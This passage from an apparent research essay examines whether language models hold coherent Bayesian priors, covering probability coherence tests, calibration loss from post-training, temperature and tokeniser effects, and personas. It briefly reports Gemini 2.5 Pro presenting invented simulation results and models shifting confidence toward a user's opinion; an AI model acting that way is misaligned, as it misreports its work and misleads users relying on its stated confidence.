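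With first-word probabilities, a statement and its negation added up to 0.74 on average, and the model favoured "no" for both in 196 of 480 pairs. Stated probabilities added up to 1.05 on average, and when the model favoured the same answer for both, that answer was usually "yes". The weights and the underlying questions were the same, so at least part of the incoherence came from the method of measurement. A researcher using only one method would have misjudged the direction of the model's bias.

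However, a distortion that affects all answers alike does not explain Potash's results. If we apply the Bayesian Sampler's shrinkage, with N = 8 and β = 1, to a coherent version of the textile plant example, the direct answer falls from 0.60 to 0.58. The other answers also shrink and now imply 0.572, so the residual is only 0.03. The bias that Zhu and Griffiths found would therefore be almost invisible in this example, and the persistent residuals must have another source that differs between items.

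Repeated reasoning mistakes may explain the incoherence, particularly for DeepSeek. It was coherent on most items, and when it wasn't, its largest errors were in the probability of the hidden factor. It seems more likely that DeepSeek used a procedure that usually works but sometimes fails in the same way than that it reported a stored belief with random error.

For *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal activations, rather than its stated answers, to estimate whether a statement was true, false or neither. They did the same for conditional statements of the form "Given x, P". In 12 instruction-tuned models, exact coherence was uncommon, but the median adjustment needed to make a set of probabilities coherent was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject.

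Fairly coherent beliefs may lie behind the less coherent answers, but this comparison can make the models look more coherent than they are. Most of the conditions are inequalities, which are easier to satisfy than equations. For example, the conditional counts as true only when P is true, so its probability must not exceed that of P. The classifiers also learned from labelled examples, as Yamin and colleagues point out about such methods in general, so some of the coherence may come from the labels.

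### Calculation, post-training and base models

Coherent answers also do not show that a model has a pretrained prior, because the model can calculate them. Potash's prompts contain all the evidence needed for an answer, and the items that state every probability only require the model to apply the rules of probability. A model that can do the arithmetic would probably answer those items coherently.

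Filbry and colleagues directly tested the effect of reasoning. In their ProteinWorld task, a model had to identify one of eight fictional protein classes from experimental results. The prompt supplied the prior and all the information needed to calculate the likelihoods. Without reasoning, the post-trained models' probabilities diverged widely from the exact posterior after only a few experiments. The newer models came close to the exact posterior when they could reason, because they wrote out the likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule. Most of their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

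A harder version had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the method, but it had no way to run one and reported invented results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a suitable simulation and came close to the right posterior. This is impressive, but the probabilities came from the program it wrote and a prior that the experimenters supplied.

Longer reasoning does not always make a model's answers more coherent. In Potash's study, the two most coherent models used about 400–500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. Wordings of the same question that prompted longer reasoning did not produce more coherent answers either. Reasoning seems to help when it lets a model carry out the calculation, and additional text after that makes little difference.

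Comparisons between base and post-trained models would be more informative about pretraining, but there are few. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) includes one for an 8B model on five tasks. It measures the distance between the distribution a model describes and the target, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The base model was within 0.10 on three tasks and below 0.20 on all five, while the instruction-tuned model was within 0.10 on all five. A base model can therefore describe a requested distribution reasonably well. But doing so does not require coherent beliefs about the world, and instruction-tuned models may fail to sample from the distributions they describe, as the paper's title indicates.

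The closest evidence on base models' coherence comes from Imran and colleagues, although their test did not ask the models to state probabilities. They cite earlier studies in which larger models broke the rules of probability less often than smaller ones. Size alone may therefore improve coherence, but larger models also tend to calculate better, which could explain the difference.

A more direct test would ask a base model and its post-trained version the same sets of related questions, without letting either model reason before answering, and measure the answers in several ways. If the base model were coherent on questions it could not work out from the prompt, that would be good evidence that pretraining had produced consistent probabilities for propositions. Incoherence would be harder to interpret because, as Hofweber and colleagues point out, it could reflect contradictions in the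 corpus.

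## Is "the model's prior" one well-defined object?

A base model and its post-trained version usually share a name but define different distributions over strings. "The model's prior" is therefore ambiguous, even if "prior" is defined so that every language model has one. Specifying a single distribution requires fixing the weights, the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), the sampling temperature and the text the model starts from.

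### Temperature, tokeniser and starting text

The temperature T controls how random a model's output is. Before drawing a token, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the trained probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens.

Suppose a model predicts coin tosses exactly as a forecaster with a uniform prior would. After one head, its odds on another are 2 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 4 to 1, which raises the forecast from 2/3 to 4/5. The three orders of two heads and one tail then have these probabilities:

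| Sequence | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Head, head, tail | 0.083 | 0.04 |
| Head, tail, head | 0.083 | 0.05 |
| Tail, head, head | 0.083 | 0.05 |

At temperature 0.5, the probability of a sequence depends on the order of heads and tails, so no prior over biases gives these forecasts. The same weights therefore have an implied prior at temperature 1 but not at 0.5. A martingale test at 0.5 would also find a drift, because after one head the probability of heads is 0.80 for the next toss and 0.82 for the one after. Temperature 1 is the most defensible choice to represent what pretraining produced, because log loss is computed from the probabilities at that setting.

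The tokeniser matters because a model assigns probabilities to token sequences, and the same text can correspond to several of them. A tokeniser might have one token for "tails" and others for "t" and "ails". If the model gives the single token a probability of 0.30 and the two-token sequence 0.02, the word has probability 0.32, but an experimenter who checks only the usual token will record 0.30. Weights trained with one tokeniser don't work with another, so in practice comparing tokenisers means comparing different models.

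Every forecast also needs a starting text, even if that is only a marker for the beginning of a document. A chat product adds the developer's instructions and a template that marks whose turn it is. These additions condition the distribution, so what one experimenter calls the prior may be what another calls the posterior given the template. Bayes' rule allows this, but the experimenter has to report the starting text.

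The effect can be large. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six post-trained models multiple-choice questions, each with an answer in either the model's own turn or the user's, and asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on the measure of confidence. A Bayesian may take the source of an answer into account, but here the extra confidence was unwarranted, because it made the models' confidence a worse guide to whether the answers were right.

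### How post-training changes the probabilities

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. To separate the effect of the chat template from that of post-training, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested three setups on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects: base models with a plain prompt, post-trained models with the same prompt, and post-trained models with the template. For each model, they sorted the probabilities into ten bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The table gives that gap in percentage points.

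| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Average of all six models | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

The change in weights causes most of the damage to calibration, and the template adds a little more. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% across the same three conditions, but the post-trained models were overconfident.

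Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found a similar pattern for open-ended questions. They drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including models with under a billion parameters, while many post-trained models were overconfident.

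Their explanation starts from log loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its log loss by about 0.03 bits per question, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. But the model has to make the correction from its first token onwards, so it must in effect be able to predict which answer it will give. That is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but much less so when it requires a long calculation. Consistent with this, base models lost their calibration on mathematics problems when they reasoned before answering. The most common answer was usually right but made up only a modest share of the samples, so the models were underconfident.

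Nakkiran and colleagues also compared the base version of Mistral 7B with a version fine-tuned on example responses and a version further trained on preferences between responses. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. Fine-tuning on examples still minimises log loss, whereas preference training does not, so the change of objective seems to affect calibration more than post-training as such does. This is only indirect evidence about Falck and colleagues' suggestion that instruction tuning makes models less Bayesian, because Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration, not the martingale property.

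Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving far from the base model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a redistribution of probability within the pretrained distribution. If r is the reward for a response and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

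(base model's probability) × exp(r/β)

Suppose the base model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. If the first earns one more unit of reward and β is 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability becomes 0.92. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of the likelihood. But if the reward reflects how much raters like an answer, the 0.92 is not a forecast and should not be treated as the posterior of the base model's prior.

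Post-training can improve calibration rather than harm it. The method in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's own confidence as a reward, and it improved calibration without lowering accuracy. Developers can also correct overconfidence after training by changing the temperature, a technique that *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes as widely used. They normally choose the new temperature using questions with known answers, so the corrected probabilities contain information that pretraining did not supply.

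Post-training may also make probabilities depend more on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the base version to how a question was paraphrased. The base model's distribution at temperature 1, given a stated starting text, is the natural object for studying what pretraining gives a model. Its calibration is good on average over many questions, but its answers to any two related questions may still be inconsistent.

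### How much of a prior do forecasts reveal?

With the settings fixed, the next candidate is the prior over latent tasks. A coin again shows how little a single forecast reveals. Each of these priors gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the first toss:

| Prior over the coin's bias | First forecast of heads | Forecast after one head |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Certainly a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
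| Two-headed or two-tailed, with equal probability | 1/2 | 1 |

The forecasters disagree completely about what to infer from one head, so a model's answer to "What is the probability of heads?" does not identify its prior. By de Finetti's theorem, forecasts for an infinite exchangeable sequence determine a unique prior, but a language model's context is finite.

The probability of a sequence of N tosses with h heads is the average of θʰ(1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ʰ under the prior, where θ is the bias. Expanding this expression gives no power of θ higher than θᴺ. The forecasts for N tosses therefore depend only on the prior's first N moments, the averages of θ, θ², …, θᴺ. Sandroni and Shmaya use this step in their uniqueness proof.

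A short list of forecasts only partly determines a model's prior. Suppose we want to know how much weight the prior gives to coin biases of 0.9 or more. A first forecast of 1/2 fixes only the mean, so the weight could be anything from 0 to 0.56. If the forecast after one head is 2/3, the variance must be 1/12, and the upper limit falls to 0.34. The uniform prior, which produces both forecasts, gives a weight of 0.10.

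Even a long sequence of tosses may not distinguish a smooth prior over a coin's bias from one that allows only a finite list of biases. By a standard result on numerical integration, k well-chosen biases with suitable weights can match the first 2k − 1 moments of the uniform prior. A list of 501 biases can therefore give the same forecasts as the uniform prior for every possible sequence of 1,000 tosses, and no prompt of that length could show which of the two a model has. This hardly matters for prediction, because priors that agree on every sequence that fits in the context produce the same behavior there. It does matter for claims about which biases the model's prior allows, because the finite list excludes almost all of those allowed by the uniform prior.

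The uncertainty is greater when experimenters record only the average prediction, as in the regression experiments. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two unknown coefficients whose sum is known to be about 1. One prior is a normal distribution that makes both coefficients likely to be near 0.5. Under the other, one coefficient is probably near 1 and the other near 0, with either equally likely to be the larger. The difference between the coefficients is therefore probably near 0 under the first prior and near 1 or −1 under the second. Both priors give an average prediction of 0 for this difference, so comparing averages would not distinguish them.

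### Some prior always fits

For sequences that are not exchangeable, some prior always fits, because we can treat the whole distribution as a single latent task with a prior probability of 1. We therefore learn nothing about a model from the fact that a prior exists.

Jackson and colleagues require that observation reveal the latent task and that knowing the task make past observations useless. These two requirements rule out this trivial answer for a coin of unknown bias. But *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning* (Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky 1997), an earlier version of the work, contains two examples in which the requirements fail to pick out one prior. The first is a sequence of fair tosses. One description has a single latent task, a coin that is always fair. Another has two equally likely tasks, in which the first toss has a bias of 2/3 or 1/3 and all later tosses are fair. Both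 descriptions give the same forecasts and meet both requirements. Jackson and colleagues count them as equivalent because they agree in the long run. That is reasonable for an endless sequence, but in-context learning takes place within a short prompt, where the early observations matter.

In the second example, no choice of latent tasks meets both requirements. New coins keep coming into use forever, each with an unknown bias unrelated to the others. Each coin returns infinitely often, so its bias makes a lasting difference to the forecasts. Leaving the biases out of the latent tasks omits something the forecaster could have learnt from past tosses, but including them makes the tasks impossible to learn fully, because there are always coins the forecaster hasn't seen yet.

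Long texts resemble this second source in some ways. A novel can introduce a new character late in the story, and a reader who has worked out the genre and the author's style still has to learn how that character speaks. If most text is like this, there may be no natural list of latent tasks for a language model to have a prior over. In that case, the claim makes sense only for narrower prompts, such as a list of examples of one task, and for a class of tasks the experimenter specified in advance.

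Fortini and Petrone describe a tradition in statistics that starts with forecasts of observable quantities and derives the model and its parameters from them. In this approach, a prior over latent tasks is a way of summarising forecasts, and several different priors may summarise the same forecasts equally well.

### Are token probabilities degrees of belief?

A prior over propositions is harder to reduce to forecasts of text. Hofweber and colleagues, who proposed the assent ratio as a measure of credence, also argue that a base model has no beliefs. Their argument is about what counts as a mistake, and they grant that the model's internal states may represent the world and may even form an accurate model of it.

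A false belief is defective just because it is false, but imagining something false is not a mistake, so a mind can represent the world without believing what it represents. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a base model's states are good or bad only to the extent that they help predict the training text. On this view, a false picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better. They conclude that base models are arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs.

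The same reasoning explains why the rules of probability might not bind a base model. Philosophers often defend those rules with an argument from accuracy, due to James Joyce. Suppose someone gives a proposition a credence of 0.7 and its negation 0.6. One can measure the inaccuracy of these credences by squaring the distance of each from the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0, and adding the results:

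| Credences in the proposition and its negation | Inaccuracy if the proposition is true | Inaccuracy if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.650 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in this way, so anyone who wants accurate credences has a reason to be coherent.

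That reason does not apply to a base model if 0.7 and 0.6 are the rates at which people in its corpus say "yes" to the two questions. Moving to 0.55 and 0.45 would bring the credences closer to the truth, but it would increase the model's log loss on the text by about 0.07 bits per question.

Hofweber and colleagues think that post-training for truthfulness can turn a model's internal states into beliefs, because it selects those states partly for being true. They acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe is true, which may not be true. They add that a post-trained model is still under pressure to match an incoherent corpus, so its contradictions might mean either that it is irrational or that it has learned the data well. In a companion study, they trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. They report that the incoherence of the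 model's probabilities tracked the incoherence of the text, as their account of base models predicts.

They go further and doubt that Bayesian updating applies even to post-trained models, because they see no clear equivalent in a language model to the evidence people get from perception or from what others tell them. This seems too strong, since a prompt that reports a test result is a lot like being told the result. A model that takes the report into account appears to be responding to evidence.

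Hofweber and colleagues also say that a model trained on text its developers selected for truth could have beliefs, while a model trained on text that merely happens to be true might not. Oddly, two networks with identical weights could then differ in whether they have beliefs, although no experiment on the networks could tell them apart. This is acceptable in a theory of what a state is for, but it makes the theory less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a model's behaviour fits a prior.

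### Belief as what best predicts behaviour

Interpretationists in philosophy avoid this problem by defining belief through behaviour. In the version by Goldstein and Lederman that Smolin and Wilder adopt, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. This definition does not depend on what the system's states are for or on whether the network stores anything resembling a belief. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to discuss such patterns of behaviour without deciding whether the models have genuine minds.

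On this view, the number that Smolin and Wilder inferred from a model's answers is a belief if it predicts the model's other answers, as it did for the strongest models. Whether a model has a prior over propositions then depends on how well a single set of probabilities predicts its statements and actions, which can be tested.

Interpretationism does not make the prior unique, however, because a choice depends on desires as well as beliefs. Suppose a model recommends screening a patient for a disease. It might give the disease a probability of 0.4 and treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, which makes screening worthwhile above a probability of 1/3. It would make the same recommendation if it gave the disease a probability of 0.25 and treated a missed case as four times as bad, because the threshold would then be 1/5. Smolin and Wilder dealt with this by stating in the prompt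 how bad each error is, but this works only if the model accepts those values. If a model tends to please its user, an agreeable answer may reflect that desire more than its beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a standard that believers ought to meet, whereas an interpretationist holds that a system must be fairly coherent to have beliefs at all, because treating a very incoherent system as a rational agent predicts its behaviour badly. If a base model answers "yes" to a question and to its negation at the rates found in its corpus, treating it as an imitator of many writers predicts its answers better. Both views then imply that the model has no credences, but for different reasons.

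### The model, the conversation or the persona

If a language model imitates writers, a belief might belong to the imitated character and not to the model. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the possible holders of such a belief. One is the model, the function that the weights define. Another is the model as it runs in one conversation, which they call a virtual instance. Chalmers prefers a thread, which can continue through a conversation even if the software switches to a different model. Beckmann and Butlin add the persona, a stable character such as the helpful assistant, which may last for only part of a conversation or recur in many.

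Chalmers rejects the view that the model itself holds the beliefs, partly because its behaviour varies too much between contexts for one set of beliefs to fit. A model also stays the same during a conversation, whereas what it seems to believe changes as the user provides information. For a Bayesian, this suggests that the weights and the starting text determine the prior, and that each conversation has its own posterior. Two conversations with the same model are then like two people who started with the same prior and received different evidence.

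The persona view fits less neatly. Suppose a base model continues text as one of two equally likely characters, who give some claim credences of 0.9 and 0.1. Asked whether the claim is true, the model assents with probability 0.5, which is neither character's credence. If it happens to answer "yes", the first character becomes nine times as likely as the second. The probability of assent to the same question a moment later is

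0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

This is a correct Bayesian update about who is speaking. No new evidence about the claim has appeared, and neither character has changed their mind.

The model can also be incoherent even when both characters are coherent. Suppose the negative form of the question is typical of sceptics, so that it raises the probability of the second character to 0.8. The model then agrees with the negation with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. Added to the 0.5 for the original claim, this gives 1.24 rather than 1. The excess comes from a change in which character is likely to be speaking, but an experimenter who attributed both answers to one believer would see a contradiction.

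Some evidence suggests that personas have a real basis inside networks, though most of it comes from post-trained models. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Lu and colleagues, who had three such models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activations. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The main direction ran from the usual assistant to figures such as ghosts and demons. Pushing the corresponding base models towards the assistant end made them favour helpful human characters, so pretraining seems to provide part of this structure.

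Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on Qwen3 32B, using a conversation in which the model had come to present itself as conscious. They edited the activations stored from its earlier turns but left the text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a ghost in the machine with the original activations and a language model with the edited ones. In normal use, the text and the weights determine these activations, so a definition of the prior does not need to specify them separately. Still, the result suggests that a persona persists partly through stored internal states.

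A model may change character without changing its beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which models that played historical figures kept largely the same internal representations of what is true. Fine-tuning that produced a broadly malicious persona changed those representations more. A prior over propositions might survive a superficial role but not a deeper change of persona. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's probabilities shift with the passage of reasoning it has just written. This supports attributing the prior to something narrower than a persona, at least for beliefs that the model forms as it reasons.

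### Could a person and a model share a common prior?

Economists and game theorists often assume that people start from the same prior and disagree only because they have different information. The best-known result that uses this assumption is the agreement theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976). If two people have the same prior, and their posterior probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

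Aumann's framework begins with a set of possible states of the world. Each state specifies everything relevant, including what each person learns. The common prior is a probability distribution over these states. Aumann represents each person's information by dividing the states into groups, and the person learns only which group contains the true state.

To prove this, suppose both people's posteriors for the event are common knowledge. Then there is a set of states, known to both to contain the true one, throughout which each person's posterior is constant. This set is made up of whole groups of states that the first person cannot tell apart. The event's probability given the set is therefore an average of the first person's posteriors in those groups, which are all equal, so it equals the first person's posterior. By the same reasoning, it equals the second person's posterior. Since both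 people use the same prior, this probability is the same for both, and their posteriors must be equal.

Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin whose bias has a uniform prior. Two people each toss it once in private, and one sees a head while the other sees a tail. Their forecasts of a head on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

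A network trained only on tosses of coins with uniformly distributed biases could fill either role in this example. Its strings are sequences of tosses, so they correspond exactly to the states that matter, and Feder and Urbanke's coin model learnt the uniform prior almost perfectly. A person who started from the uniform prior would have almost the same prior as the network.

A model trained on ordinary text has a distribution over strings, which does not by itself determine probabilities for facts about the world. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 that tomorrow's weather report will describe today as rainy, and 0.2 that it will describe it as dry. If reports are always right, this implies a 0.8 probability of rain. If reports are right about every rainy day but also describe half of all dry days as rainy, it implies a probability of 0.6, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The distribution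 over strings is the same in both cases, so to get a probability of rain we also need to know how the reports depend on the weather.

An experimenter would therefore have to supply a mapping from text to states. This mapping includes a rule for deciding which strings give the same answer, which Nakkiran and colleagues call a collapsing function. The assent ratio of Hofweber and colleagues serves a similar purpose for yes-or-no questions. The probability of an answer is then the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it. The experimenter also has to justify treating the probability that the model gives an answer as the model's probability that the answer is true. Good calibration supports this on average, but not for any single question.

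The answers must also fit together into one distribution over states. Ten yes-or-no propositions allow 1,024 combinations, and ten separate probabilities don't determine how likely each combination is. If rain and a delayed train each have probability 1/2, they might always occur together or never. The experimenter would also have to ask about combinations, and the answers would define a distribution only if they were coherent.

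Another mapping has to connect prompts with information. The sentence "the coin landed heads" in a prompt establishes that someone wrote it, and how much it shows about the coin depends on who wrote it and why. Aumann gives an example of this problem between two people. A forecaster with a uniform prior who sees three heads in four tosses gives heads a probability of 2/3, the same as after a single toss that lands heads. Someone who hears only "2/3" can't tell how much evidence it is based on, so the two people also need a shared prior over how many tosses each of them made. A model that reads a user's stated probability needs a similar prior over the evidence the user has.

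It is also unclear whether a model and a person are supposed to share a prior before the model's pretraining or after it. John Harsanyi argued that people who have received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If the pretraining corpus counts as information, a trained model's probabilities are already a posterior, and its prior is whatever came before training. It is hard to see why a network with random weights should share that prior with a person. If the trained model's probabilities are the prior, a person who has read different things has no obvious reason to share it.

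Agreement between a model and its user in conversation would not settle the matter. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that training on human feedback can lead models to adjust their confidence towards the user's opinion, whether or not the user is right. A model that did this would agree with people whose priors differed completely from one another. One check would be to tell the model that the user's estimate came from a random number generator. A Bayesian would ignore the estimate, while a model that defers to its user might still move towards it.
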